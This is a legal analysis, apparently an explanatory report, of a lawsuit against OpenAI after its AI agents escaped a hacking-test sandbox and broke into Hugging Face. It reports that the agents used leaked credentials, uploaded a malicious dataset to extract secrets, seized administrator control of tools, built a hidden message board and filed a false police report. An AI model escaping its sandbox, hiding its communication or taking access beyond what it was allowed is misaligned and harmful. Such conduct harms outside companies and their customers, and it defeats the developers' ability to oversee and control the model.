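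Even if OpenAI overcame all of this and won on federal standing, the lawsuit would not end. A federal judge who finds that the court lacks jurisdiction over a removed case must normally send it back to state court rather than dismiss it. The defendant who removed the case must also show that the federal court can hear it, so to stay there OpenAI would have to argue that LASST has an injury under Article III. If OpenAI instead argued that LASST has no such injury and won, the case would return to San Francisco Superior Court, where the judge would apply the 2023 ruling.

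OpenAI's deadline to remove the case to federal court may also have passed. A defendant normally has 30 days after service to do so, so if LASST served its complaint soon after filing it on September 29, the deadline passed in the fall. Adding a federal claim to the complaint could give OpenAI another chance to remove the case, so LASST has a good reason to bring only California claims.

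## Suing over a break-in at another company

LASST's main claim is that OpenAI violated CDAFA, California's anti-hacking law. CDAFA lets the victim of a hack sue the hacker, but the victim of the July hack was Hugging Face. LASST therefore relies on CDAFA indirectly, by suing under the UCL, which has its own rule about who may sue.

### What the anti-hacking law forbids

CDAFA, section 502 of the California Penal Code, is mainly a criminal law. One offense is accessing a computer system, or causing access to it, "knowingly and without permission", even if the intruder doesn't damage or take anything. Other offenses include copying data and introducing a "computer contaminant", code such as a virus that is designed to change, damage or transmit information without its owner's permission.

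According to Bot Mutiny, LASST alleges all three. It says the agents first asked for access to private datasets, using Hugging Face credentials that had leaked. They then uploaded a malicious dataset of their own, which made the company's servers reveal confidential information, including credentials for its live systems. A human hacker who did this would have little defense.

LASST will find it harder to prove that OpenAI acted "knowingly". According to the California Attorney General's complaint, OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later. If so, none of its employees knew at the time that the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. Lotz reports that LASST alleges employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". People are willfully blind if they strongly suspect something and deliberately avoid finding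 out whether it is true.

LASST says the agents had reached the internet by May 26, more than six weeks before the attack. A client alert by the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) puts the escape on July 9. Both dates could be right if the agents escaped twice, since OpenAI took the compromised system offline on July 5 before resuming its tests. If the earlier date is right, OpenAI had much longer to notice the escape, but failing to notice is not willful blindness. The shutdown suggests that OpenAI had found at least part of the problem and tried to fix it. LASST's case would be much stronger if, for example, an engineer had warned that the agents would probably escape again and a manager had chosen not to check.

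LASST might also argue that OpenAI legally knew whatever its agents knew. It cites METR's finding that some agents' reasoning described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical". Courts often treat a company as knowing what its employees know, but there is little law on whether this extends to the reasoning of its software.

### Who may sue under the anti-hacking law

Under CDAFA, the "owner or lessee" of the affected computer, system, program or data can sue if the violation caused them damage or loss. A successful plaintiff can get an injunction and compensation, including the reasonable cost of checking whether the intruder changed anything. The court may also award legal fees, and punitive damages if the violation was willful and the defendant acted with malice, fraud or oppression.

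Hugging Face clearly fits this description. A customer who owned one of the five datasets that the agents reached might also fit it, if the intrusion caused that customer a loss. LASST owned neither the computers nor the data, so it would lose if it sued directly under CDAFA, no matter how many hours its staff spent dealing with the hack.

### Borrowing a law through the Unfair Competition Law

Lawyers say a plaintiff "borrows" another law when using the UCL's unlawful prong to enforce it. In *Stop Youth Addiction, Inc. v. Lucky Stores, Inc.* (1998), a for-profit corporation accused the supermarket chain Lucky of selling cigarettes to minors, which the Penal Code forbids. Lucky argued that the legislature had left enforcement of the tobacco laws to public officials. The California Supreme Court let the case continue, holding that it did not matter whether the tobacco laws allowed private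 suits, because the UCL did.

Stop Youth Addiction sued before Proposition 64, so it did not have to show a loss, although it would have to today. Proposition 64 changed who may sue under the UCL, but not which laws a plaintiff may borrow.

The court confirmed this in *Rose v. Bank of America, N.A.* (2013). Customers accused the bank of failing to disclose fee increases properly, as the federal Truth in Savings Act required. In 2001, Congress had repealed the provision that let customers sue under that act, and the bank argued that the customers were trying to revive it. Justice Corrigan disagreed, because a plaintiff who borrows a law under the UCL is enforcing the UCL, not the borrowed law. Congress had also left states free to keep their own laws on the subject if they were consistent with the federal act.

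Like Stop Youth Addiction, LASST is not among those the borrowed law was written to protect, and like the bank's customers, it has to show a loss of its own. Neither of those cases involved an outsider whose only loss was staff time, but the foie gras case came close. Public officials enforce California's foie gras ban, which gives animal welfare groups no right to sue. The Animal Legal Defense Fund based its Unfair Competition Law claim on that ban and relied on its diverted staff time for standing.

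OpenAI could object that a UCL suit evades the legislature's choice to let only owners and lessees sue under CDAFA's civil clause, rather than anyone harmed by a hack. That limit seems to have less effect if LASST can use the UCL to enforce the same prohibition.

LASST has a good reply. CDAFA's civil clause provides remedies "in addition to any other civil remedy available", so the legislature expected other laws to apply to hacking too. CDAFA's limit on who can sue would also still matter, because only owners and lessees can recover damages under it. A UCL plaintiff must show an economic loss and can usually get only an injunction.

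Courts do not let plaintiffs base UCL claims on some laws. In *Zhang v. Superior Court* (2013), the California Supreme Court said that policyholders cannot base a UCL claim only on breaches of the state's Unfair Insurance Practices Act, because an earlier ruling had barred private suits under that act. OpenAI would need to find a similar bar in CDAFA. CDAFA does not mention groups like LASST, but that is probably not enough, since the tobacco laws did not mention private plaintiffs either.

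To base a UCL claim on CDAFA, LASST must prove every element of a CDAFA violation. If OpenAI did not "knowingly" cause the access, it did not violate CDAFA, and that UCL claim fails. LASST could still have standing, but only its unfair-practices claim would remain.

Location could cause a smaller dispute. Constantin describes LASST as a New York nonprofit, and Hugging Face is also based in New York. Under CDAFA, anyone who causes a computer in one jurisdiction to be accessed from another is treated as having accessed it in both. California courts have also let people from other states sue under the UCL over wrongful conduct in California. OpenAI is based in San Francisco, so LASST's claim is unlikely to fail because of where its staff are, although OpenAI could ask where its own engineers ran the tests.

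### The ban on blaming the AI

LASST cites section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, passed as AB 316, to stop OpenAI from blaming its agents. The section applies to a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that is "alleged to have caused a harm to the plaintiff".

Under section 1714.46, a company whose delivery robot knocks over a pedestrian cannot avoid liability by arguing that the robot chose its own route. The section still allows other defenses and evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault, so the company can still argue that a cyclist pushed the robot or that no reasonable company would have foreseen the accident.

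The words "to the plaintiff" in section 1714.46 create a problem for LASST, because the agents broke into Hugging Face's computers, not LASST's. OpenAI could argue that the section does not apply because LASST's loss came from its own decision to hold briefings. LASST could answer that the section requires only an allegation of harm and does not limit the kind of harm, so it can cover lost staff time.

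This dispute largely repeats the one over standing. If a judge decides that the hack did not cause LASST's loss, LASST cannot sue and section 1714.46 does not matter. If the judge decides that the hack did cause the loss, it would be awkward to hold that the agents caused LASST no harm. A judge could still hold both, because "harm" might mean a more direct injury than the UCL requires. Section 1714.46 comes right after the Civil Code's general rules on negligence, which gives that reading some support.

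Section 1714.46 may not help LASST much even if it applies. LASST has to prove that OpenAI acted "knowingly", so OpenAI's reply that no employee knew about the break-in disputes part of LASST's case rather than raising a separate defense. LASST could say that this reply is the argument the section forbids, reworded. OpenAI seems to have the stronger argument, because a company can be unaware of a hack whether an AI agent or a human contractor carried it out.

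LASST's complaint also reads too much into section 1714.46. According to Bot Mutiny, the complaint argues that OpenAI developed and deployed the AI that caused the harm and "is thus responsible". The section stops a defendant from using one defense, but a plaintiff still has to prove that the defendant broke some other law.

Section 1714.46 also does not give anyone a right to sue. Someone who was merely outraged by the hack could cite it to stop OpenAI from blaming its agents, but OpenAI would still win because that person lost no money or property.

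### Hugging Face and its customers

Several parties, including LASST, have sued OpenAI over the hack or could do so. The table below compares what each would have to show and what it could obtain.

| Plaintiff | Does it need a loss of its own? | What it could obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Yes, from the break-in | Damages and an injunction, and possibly punitive damages and legal fees |
| A customer whose data the agents reached | Yes, from the access to its data | The same, for its own losses |
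| LASST | Yes, and it relies mainly on diverted staff time | An injunction, and possibly legal fees |
| The four nonprofits that sued on November 12 | Yes, each of them | An injunction, and possibly legal fees |
| The attorney general | No | An injunction, civil penalties, restitution, surrender of profits, and an order to end a public nuisance |

Hugging Face has the strongest private claim but has not sued. It asked for the $100 million of computing power so that developers and researchers could build cybersecurity tools, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*. A lawsuit might well produce less. If Hugging Face's engineers spent 2,000 hours responding to the hack at a cost of $100 an hour, that part of its damages would be $200,000. Nobody has published its actual costs, which may be much higher. Even so, a court could not order OpenAI to fund research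 for the whole field just because the incident was important.

Whitmer has not publicly specified the "structural reasons" he cited for Hugging Face's inaction. One possible reason is that the chipmaker Nvidia agreed in September to buy Hugging Face for about $12.93 billion, according to Law360's *Nvidia Buying Open-Source AI Firm Hugging Face For $12.9B*. A company being sold often avoids new lawsuits, and Nvidia sells chips to OpenAI. The US Justice Department was examining the purchase in October, according to Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026), and that gives Nvidia and Hugging Face another reason to be cautious. But no report connects the sale with the decision not to sue, and Hugging Face was already negotiating with OpenAI in July, before Nvidia announced the deal.

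Hugging Face could still change its mind and sue. CDAFA gives a victim three years from the date of the violation or its discovery, whichever is later, so Hugging Face's deadline is in July 2029. If it sued, LASST could no longer say that the obvious plaintiff was doing nothing, but LASST's own loss and standing would not change.

### The attorney general

Attorney General Rob Bonta can sue without having suffered a loss, so OpenAI cannot defeat his case with any of its likely objections to LASST's staff hours.

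He can also ask for much more, including civil penalties of up to $2,500 for each violation. The total would depend on how a court counts violations. If it counted one for each of the 80 or so times OpenAI reportedly lost control of its agents, the maximum would be about $200,000 for each defendant, a trivial sum for OpenAI. But the state also accuses OpenAI of misleading its users and the public, and a court could count far more violations for misleading statements. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 for each violation.

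The attorney general can demand documents before suing, which a private group like LASST cannot do. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in September. Bonta complains that the company mostly sent back public information, blog posts and redacted documents. But he also learned of the 80 or so incidents from OpenAI, so his investigation has already produced something LASST could use.

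The two lawsuits partly overlap. The caption of Bonta's complaint cites the UCL and California's public nuisance statute but not CDAFA, although a UCL claim can rely on a law that the caption does not list. Bonta also argues that OpenAI misled the public, a claim LASST has not made.

### The suit against five AI developers

The nonprofits that sued on November 12 are Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) describes them as a coalition of online safety and consumer advocacy groups.

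Even if LASST wins on standing, these groups will have to connect a loss of their own to each of the five companies. A group that spent 40 hours briefing officials on the Hugging Face hack could attribute those hours to OpenAI, but not to Meta. Irreplaceable Education Fund's complaint opens with the hack and other incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents, including a false report to the Philadelphia police.

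Their request to halt frontier AI development is also much broader than LASST's. If LASST's case reaches a ruling first, judges could decide whether diverted staff time is enough for standing without also deciding whether to halt that development.

### Whether the hacking is likely to happen again

LASST wants an injunction, which courts do not issue to punish past conduct. The UCL covers anyone who "has engaged" in unfair competition, but a Court of Appeal held in *Madrid v. Perot Systems Corp.* (2005) that a plaintiff seeking an injunction must still show a threat that the misconduct will continue or happen again.

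According to Constantin, LASST argues that OpenAI's agents will probably break out again unless the court acts, and points to the other hacks that became public after July. The state's complaint, Stanciuc reports, describes agents obtaining administrator access to important OpenAI systems, including one that stores passwords and keys. OpenAI has also warned dozens of other organizations that its agents entered their systems.

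This is good evidence that the July hack was not an isolated accident. It is weaker evidence about the future, because incidents that became public after the hack may have happened before it, as the May attack on RubyGems did. OpenAI says it has since strengthened its safeguards, and a judge would want to know how many times agents have escaped under the new ones.

The answer also depends on what caused the break-in. TechSpot reported that some security researchers blamed a misconfigured test environment. If one bad setting was responsible and OpenAI has corrected it, an injunction would do little. But if capable agents tend to find ways out of whatever environment their developers build, a repeat is much more likely. The number of reported incidents makes the second explanation more plausible, though one badly designed testing system could also have caused many of them.

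### What an injunction could require

A court can hold someone in contempt for disobeying an injunction, so the order has to make clear what it forbids. Courts are wary of orders that merely tell a defendant to obey the law. As a Court of Appeal explained in *City of Redwood City v. Moore* (1965), such an order could expose someone to contempt for a new violation unrelated to the original case.

Read literally, LASST's request to bar "engaging in unlawful or unfair business practices" would let LASST bring OpenAI back to court over a billing dispute or an unpaid overtime claim. A judge would probably refuse the request or limit it to the practices that led to the hack. The request to forbid unfair practices that threaten serious harm to the public is narrower, but OpenAI's engineers still could not tell from it which tests they may run.

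The request about unauthorized access to computers is much clearer, but its weakness is the word "knowingly". If the court grants it and agents later break into another company without any employee noticing, OpenAI could say that it did not knowingly cause the access and so did not disobey the order. The injunction might then do little to prevent the kind of accident LASST is worried about.

An order about testing methods would be more useful. For instance, a court could forbid OpenAI from running hacking evaluations on a network with any path to the internet, or require it to stop all such tests as soon as it finds that an agent has escaped. OpenAI could easily tell whether it was complying. LASST's complaint asks for "any other relief deemed just and proper", which leaves room for such terms, but LASST would need technical evidence to support them. OpenAI would reply that judges should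 not design AI experiments, and California courts sometimes refuse UCL injunctions that would require them to supervise a complex industry.

LASST's injunction would mostly protect other people's computers, so OpenAI might argue that LASST has to bring a class action. The court left that question open in the doctors' case. LASST can cite *McGill v. Citibank, N.A.* (2017), in which the California Supreme Court held that a plaintiff who has lost money or property doesn't have to bring a class action to seek an injunction that mainly benefits the public.

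### Whether the state's suit makes LASST's unnecessary

The UCL does not require private plaintiffs to wait for the attorney general, so Bonta's lawsuit does not affect LASST's standing, though it could make LASST's case less useful.

Both cases are in San Francisco Superior Court, and a judge could handle them together or pause LASST's until the state's is over. If Bonta obtained a detailed injunction on how OpenAI tests its models, the judge might see no reason to grant LASST another one. A settlement could cause a harder dispute, because OpenAI could argue that it binds LASST too. In *Citizens for Open Access to Sand and Tide v. Seadrift Association* (1998), a Court of Appeal held that a public access group could not relitigate beach access rights that state agencies had already settled on the public's behalf. LASST would say that it sued over its own loss, but OpenAI's argument would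 have some force because the injunction LASST wants would mainly protect the public.

LASST's case would be most useful if the state settled for a payment alone, or if Bonta's successor lost interest. LASST might also press the CDAFA claim harder than the state does.

The state's suit could also affect whether LASST recovers its legal fees. The UCL does not provide for them, so LASST would probably rely on section 1021.5 of the Code of Civil Procedure. That section lets a court make the losing side pay if private enforcement was necessary and the lawsuit enforced an important public right and brought the public a significant benefit. LASST filed seven weeks before Bonta, which helps show that its suit was necessary. But if the state then did most of the work, a judge could find LASST's contribution unnecessary and refuse to award fees.

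LASST might recover attorney's fees even without a judgment. In *Graham v. DaimlerChrysler Corp.* (2004), the California Supreme Court allowed fees when a lawsuit with some merit prompts the defendant to provide the relief the plaintiff wanted, as long as the plaintiff made a reasonable attempt to settle before suing. If OpenAI tightened its testing next year, LASST would have to show that its lawsuit was a substantial reason for the change, which would be difficult with the attorney general, the four nonprofits and the press all demanding changes. A fee award would cover the hours LASST's lawyers spent on the lawsuit, though those hours cannot count toward its standing.

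## The charge that OpenAI unfairly pushes harms onto others

If LASST cannot prove that OpenAI "knowingly" caused the break-in at Hugging Face, it will still have its claim under the unfair prong of the Unfair Competition Law (UCL). That claim is mainly about decisions OpenAI made before the attack. LASST objects to the company's "insistence on externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making". It also argues that taking such risks for private gain is immoral, unethical and substantially injurious.

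OpenAI could not defeat this claim just by showing that it meant no harm. In *Cortez v. Purolator Air Filtration Products Co.* (2000), the California Supreme Court wrote that the UCL imposes strict liability, so a business can be liable without intending to do anything wrong. But a judge would still have to decide what makes a practice unfair, and California courts have disagreed about that since the 1990s.

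### How skipping a safeguard can pay

When a business pushes a cost onto outsiders, economists call that cost an externality. A common example is a factory whose smoke dirties the neighbors' laundry. The owner has little financial reason to install a filter, because the neighbors pay for the extra washing.

AI testing can create the same incentive. Suppose a developer can spend $200,000 to run a hacking test on a completely isolated network. If it uses its ordinary network instead, there is a 2% chance that its agents will escape and do $50 million of damage to other companies. An escape would also cost the developer $5 million in repairs and lost business. Multiplying each loss by its probability gives the expected costs:

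| Developer's choice | Expected cost to the developer | Expected cost to outsiders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for isolation | $200,000 | $0 | $200,000 |
| Use the ordinary network | $100,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,100,000 |

The developer saves $100,000 on average by skipping the safeguard, while outsiders lose $1 million. If the developer had to pay for all the damage, it would choose isolation.

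The prospect of lawsuits changes this calculation only if victims are likely to sue and win. If the outsiders had a one in 20 chance of recovering their losses, the developer's expected cost on the ordinary network would rise from $100,000 to $150,000, but skipping the safeguard would still be cheaper. Hugging Face has not sued, and The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* called a lawsuit unlikely because the two companies had spent the two weeks after the hack praising each other.

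LASST's suit does not seek damages, so it would not make OpenAI pay for the harm either. An injunction instead requires a safeguard, even if the developer would save money without it.

Hugging Face could also shift the cost back to OpenAI by negotiating. When its chief executive asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power, he was in effect asking it to pay for its own test, and probably a good deal more. But such a payment would not compensate anyone else who lost something because of the hack.

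Neither lawsuits nor bargaining can fully correct the incentive if the damage could exceed everything the developer owns. A company worth $10 billion that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $100 billion disaster imposes an expected loss of $10 million. But it can't lose more than its $10 billion, so its own expected loss is only $1 million. Irreplaceable Education Fund's complaint cites Anthropic's warning, in a November filing for its stock offering, that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. This problem matters more in that suit, which is about catastrophic risks, than in LASST's, since nobody has suggested that the July hack did damage close to that scale.

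### Who paid, and what OpenAI knew

LASST claims that OpenAI's test harmed others, that the company knowingly took that risk, and that doing so was unfair. A judge could accept the first two claims, which are factual, and still reject the legal claim of unfairness.

The test's burden on others is hard to dispute. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, Hugging Face reconstructed a timeline of about 17,600 logged events, closed two paths that allowed intruders to run code, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced its credentials. For the analysis, it had to run a Chinese AI model, GLM 5.2, on its own hardware because other AI providers' guardrails could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from an attacker. It found no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets. In its own suit, the state similarly objects that the public has to pay to protect itself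 from unsafe experiments.

What OpenAI knew is much less clear. Bot Mutiny reports LASST's allegation that on June 26 the agents seized administrator control of Artifactory, a software tool OpenAI had made available to them inside the sandbox. After the July 5 shutdown and the restart two days later, the agents quickly built a new hidden message board. Resuming the tests with the same weakness would look like a deliberate risk if OpenAI's engineers understood by July 5 what the agents had been doing, but more like a careless repair if they thought they had fixed the problem. The engineers' messages between the shutdown and the restart would be some of the most useful evidence in the case.

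OpenAI could have known that the tests were risky without knowing that its agents were inside Hugging Face, just as a driver can know that their brakes are failing without knowing whom they will hit. LASST might therefore win on unfairness even if it loses on the anti-hacking law. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade and deliberately removed protections during its experiments. If true, that would be good evidence that OpenAI understood the general danger, but not that it expected this network to fail.

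Every busy road and chemical plant imposes risks on people who did not choose them, so that alone may not be enough reason for the law to call such a gamble unfair. The statute does not define "unfair", so courts have developed several tests.

### Weighing harm against usefulness

In *South Bay Chevrolet v. General Motors Acceptance Corp.* (1999), a car dealer objected to how its lender calculated interest. The lender charged interest for 365 days a year but set the daily rate as if a year had 360. On a $1 million loan at 9%, this method raises the annual interest from $90,000 to $91,250. The Court of Appeal said a judge must weigh "the utility of the defendant's conduct against the gravity of the harm". The dealer lost, largely because it had known how the lender calculated interest.

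The court also repeated an older formula, under which a practice is unfair if it is "immoral, unethical, oppressive, unscrupulous or substantially injurious to consumers". LASST's wording closely follows this formula. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces a similar federal law, developed it in 1964 for a rule about cigarettes, and California courts later borrowed it. The Commission stopped relying on immorality as a test of unfairness in 1980.

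This is probably LASST's best test, because it lets a judge consider how little it would have cost OpenAI to avoid the harm. In the example above, $200,000 of isolation would have prevented an expected loss of $1 million to outsiders, so skipping it would be hard to justify. Nobody has published the real figures. LASST would need OpenAI's records of what better isolation would have cost and how long it would have delayed the tests, as well as evidence of Hugging Face's losses.

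OpenAI can reasonably reply that hacking tests make AI safer. Before releasing a model, a developer needs to know how well it can attack computers. If engineers tested it only with its usual filters on, they might underestimate what a criminal who bypassed those filters could do. The public benefits from that knowledge, so it would be wrong to treat OpenAI's reasons as purely selfish.

But LASST can compare the test OpenAI ran with a safer version of it, so it does not have to argue that OpenAI should have canceled the tests. Removing the filters inside a properly sealed network would have produced much the same information without endangering Hugging Face. OpenAI could answer that sealing the network completely would have made the test less realistic, since agents often need to download software to do their work. That seems a good reason to build a more secure connection, but a weak reason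 to resume the tests two days after finding that agents had compromised the existing connection.

The parties might also disagree about whose harm counts. *South Bay* refers to harm to the "alleged victim". If that means only LASST, a judge would weigh dozens of hours of staff time against the benefits of a major research program, and OpenAI would probably win. LASST would argue that it needs to show its own loss only to bring the case, and that the judge should then consider everyone the practice harmed. LASST's reading fits the purpose of the UCL better, especially when the plaintiff wants an injunction that would protect the public.

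### Looking for a policy the legislature has adopted

The California Supreme Court criticized the older definitions of unfairness in *Cel-Tech Communications, Inc. v. Los Angeles Cellular Telephone Co.* (1999). A phone retailer had sued one of the two companies then licensed to provide cellular service in Los Angeles. The company sold phones below cost and made up the difference on service, which the retailer could not do. Justice Chin, who later dissented in *Kwikset*, called the definitions "too amorphous" and warned judges against imposing their own ideas of what is fair.

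Chin held that a business suing a competitor must show conduct that threatens to violate an antitrust law, violates the policy or spirit of one, or otherwise significantly threatens competition. He expressly limited this test to suits between competitors, but some Courts of Appeal have since used part of his reasoning in consumer cases. *Gregory v. Albertson's, Inc.* (2002) concerned a supermarket that had closed while the chain kept its lease. The court required a plaintiff who relies on public policy to tie that policy to a specific constitutional, statutory or regulatory provision.

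The most obvious law for LASST to cite is the anti-hacking law, whose opening lines state that the legislature aims to protect businesses, individuals and government agencies from unauthorized access to their computers. OpenAI would reply that the legislature chose to forbid only *knowing* access. If a judge condemned accidental access as unfair, LASST could avoid having to prove knowledge, which is what makes its other claim difficult.

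LASST can answer with *Cel-Tech*, where Chin explained that a plaintiff cannot call something unfair if the legislature has permitted it, but that failing to forbid something is not the same as permitting it. Nothing in the anti-hacking law permits a developer to let its agents get into other people's computers by accident. Still, a judge might think that the further LASST's claim moves from what the law forbids, the weaker its link to the law's policy becomes.

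LASST could also rely on section 1714 of the Civil Code, which makes people responsible for injuries they cause by failing to take ordinary care. The section closely fits LASST's complaint that OpenAI pushes harms onto others, because one purpose of negligence law is to make careless people bear the losses they cause. But section 1714 covers almost all careless conduct. If it were specific enough to support an unfairness claim, a plaintiff could turn nearly any business accident into a case of unfair competition.

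Some courts have gone further than *Gregory* and also required consumers to meet Chin's antitrust test, which LASST would struggle to do. It could argue that a developer that skips expensive safeguards gains an advantage over more careful rivals, such as the $200,000 it saves in the example above. But LASST would need evidence that OpenAI's savings threatened competition, for example by letting it release models faster than companies that tested more safely. None of the reports about the complaint mention such evidence, and OpenAI says every major AI lab has identified the same problem.

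### The federal test

In *Camacho v. Automobile Club of Southern California* (2006), an uninsured driver had been in an accident with someone the Automobile Club insured. The club paid its customer's claim and then tried to collect the money from the uninsured driver, Camacho, who called its methods unfair. The Court of Appeal thought antitrust principles were a poor guide to consumer cases and adopted the Federal Trade Commission's modern test instead. Under that test, a practice is unfair if it meets these conditions:

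- It causes consumers a substantial injury.
- Benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh the injury.
- Consumers could not reasonably have avoided it.

Camacho lost, in part because he could have avoided the problem by buying the insurance that state law required.

LASST would have to show that the hack substantially injured consumers, and there is little public evidence that it did. The agents reached five customer datasets, but it isn't clear what those customers lost. Under the Commission's test, a small harm to many people counts as substantial, and so does a significant risk of concrete harm. Evidence that the agents could have altered widely used models would therefore help LASST, even though Hugging Face found no sign that they did. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the agents gained the ability to change some of Hugging Face's private source code.

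The Commission has used the same test against companies with poor computer security. In *FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide Corp.* (2015), it accused a hotel company of failing to protect guests' payment card details from hackers, who broke in three times. A federal appeals court rejected the company's argument that a business cannot be treating its customers unfairly when criminals have attacked the business itself. It would be even harder for OpenAI to blame someone else, because its own agents were the intruders. But the hotel's guests had trusted it with their data, while Hugging Face's customers may have had no dealings with OpenAI.

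Those customers could hardly have avoided the hack, because they had no warning of OpenAI's tests and no control over Hugging Face's security. OpenAI could argue that Hugging Face should have protected its systems better, since the agents used leaked credentials and weaknesses that Hugging Face fixed only afterward, but those security lapses do not make the hack fair.

LASST, by contrast, could have avoided its own loss of staff time by not responding. Under the 2023 ruling, time spent on a voluntary response can still count as lost money or property for standing, but it would be much harder to call that loss an injury LASST could not reasonably have avoided. If the judge used the *Camacho* test, LASST would therefore need to rely on its staff time for standing and on other people's injuries to prove unfairness.

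### Which test the judge might use

In *Nationwide Biweekly Administration, Inc. v. Superior Court* (2020), the California Supreme Court described the disagreement over which test to use for unfairness to consumers but did not resolve it, and it does not appear to have done so since. District attorneys in that case sought penalties against a company over its mortgage payment program, and the court held that the company had no right to a jury.

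Other courts still use more than one test. In *Epic Games, Inc. v. Apple, Inc.* (2023), the Ninth Circuit upheld an injunction against Apple's rules that stopped app developers from telling users about other ways to pay. It relied on both the balancing test and a link to antitrust policy. In *Beverage v. Apple, Inc.* (2024), a California appeals court rejected a related suit by players of Epic's game Fortnite because it thought antitrust law permitted the conduct they challenged. Neither decision settles which test applies to consumer cases in California.

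LASST does not compete with OpenAI and is not suing as a consumer. The doctors' association that won the 2023 ruling also sued under the unfair prong, but Justice Evans decided only whether the association had standing, so she did not need to choose a test for unfairness.

A California trial judge must normally follow the Courts of Appeal, but may choose between their decisions when they conflict. The San Francisco judge could therefore use any of these tests in LASST's case. A cautious judge might apply all of them, so that a higher court could choose any one without sending the case back. LASST could well succeed on the balancing test and on *Gregory*'s version of the policy test, so it has a reasonable chance of surviving a demurrer on this claim.

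### Accidents and business victims

OpenAI's simplest objection is that the harm was accidental. In *Klein v. Earth Elements, Inc.* (1997), the Court of Appeal held that a pet food company's unintentional sale of contaminated dog food was not an unfair business practice, although the company could be liable in other ways. The company's business harmed the owners whose pets fell ill, but the UCL did not cover that externality.

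LASST's best response is that OpenAI's conduct went beyond a single mistake. A closer comparison is a pet food company that finds contamination in its factory, stops production for two days, restarts without properly cleaning the machines and ships another bad batch. This comparison depends on what OpenAI knew by July 7, which is still in dispute. The later reports of agents escaping help show a pattern, but they are weak evidence that OpenAI acted unfairly in July if it learned of the escapes only afterward.

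OpenAI could also argue that almost every industry imposes some risk on outsiders. Trucks kill pedestrians, and a trucking company does not act unfairly just by sending its trucks onto the road. This is a good objection to the claim that every externality is unfair, and LASST would be unwise to defend that claim. Its charge is more plausible if it means that OpenAI took a risk it could have greatly reduced at modest cost. Knowingly sending out a truck with faulty brakes is different from accepting the ordinary dangers of driving.

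OpenAI could also argue that the main victim, Hugging Face, is a sophisticated company that can look after itself. In *Linear Technology Corp. v. Applied Materials, Inc.* (2007), a chip company sued its equipment suppliers over the terms of their contracts. The Court of Appeal held that a sophisticated company could not use the UCL in a contract dispute that did not involve the public or individual consumers.

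The comparison is weak, because Hugging Face had no contract allowing OpenAI to test agents on its servers and could not have negotiated the terms of an attack it didn't expect. The UCL protects businesses as well as consumers, and even the Commission's 1964 formula covered injury to "competitors or other businessmen". The objection is stronger under *Camacho*, because a judge might refuse to count Hugging Face as a consumer. LASST could then need evidence about the individual developers and small companies that use the platform.

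Another objection is that OpenAI should not be held responsible for what its agents did on their own. A California statute bars that defense, and existing principles may lead to much the same result even without it. According to The Next Web, the lawyer Ilia Kolochenko thought the operator of an AI security testing tool would probably be liable if something went wrong, even if another company had supplied the model. OpenAI both developed the models and ran the test, so it would have trouble shifting responsibility to a customer or supplier.

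### Whether a court should decide how to test AI

Even if LASST's claim meets one of the tests, a judge may decline to hear it. Under the doctrine of judicial abstention, a California court may refuse an injunction if it would have to settle complex economic policy, or if supervising the order would be too burdensome and there are better ways to deal with the problem. LASST asks only for injunctions and legal fees, so abstention could end its whole case.

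*Desert Healthcare District v. PacifiCare FHP, Inc.* (2001) is the most useful precedent for OpenAI because it also concerned pushing risk onto others. PacifiCare, a health insurer, paid a physicians' group a fixed amount for each patient, and the group was responsible for paying hospitals. This passed the risk that patients would need expensive care from the insurer to the group. When the group went bankrupt, a hospital's owner with unpaid bills accused PacifiCare of shifting the risk unfairly. The Court of Appeal declined to intervene because it would have had to decide how insurers, doctors and hospitals should divide financial risk across the health care system.

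OpenAI could argue that LASST is asking for something similar. A judge would have to weigh the benefits of AI research against the danger of rare accidents to decide how much risk is too much, and might then have to revise the order as models improve. Legislators can hear from the whole industry and change a rule that doesn't work, while a judge hears mainly from the parties and their experts.

However, state law allows PacifiCare's method of payment, and nobody has suggested that it allows an AI developer to break into another company. California also has no agency that approves AI tests in advance, so OpenAI can't easily point to a regulator already doing the job. In *Arce v. Kaiser Foundation Health Plan, Inc.* (2010), a Court of Appeal refused to abstain from a claim that an insurer had wrongly denied treatment for autism, because the trial judge could decide it by interpreting a contract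 and a statute, which judges do routinely.

The outcome may therefore depend on how much LASST asks for. A judge could order OpenAI to keep its hacking tests off internet-connected networks without deciding how quickly AI should advance. An order against every test that "threatens serious harm on the public" would require the judge to make many more decisions about research policy. Abstention is a bigger risk for the nonprofits that sued in November. Bot Mutiny reported that the practices they challenge include developing artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds humans at most mental work) and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. A judge probably could not forbid either without setting policy for an entire industry.

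### Unfairness and standing

LASST can present its own staff hours as a small part of the cost that OpenAI pushed onto others, which would connect its standing to its main complaint about the company. But not everything that people spend because of an accident is an externality in the usual sense. If a factory's smoke leads a neighbor to buy an air filter, an economist would count the filter as a cost of the pollution, but probably not the salary of a journalist who writes about the factory. LASST's work falls somewhere between the two, since it was trying to reduce a danger but was not protecting its own computers. California law may still count those hours as a loss, because a court looks at whether the practice threatened LASST's mission.

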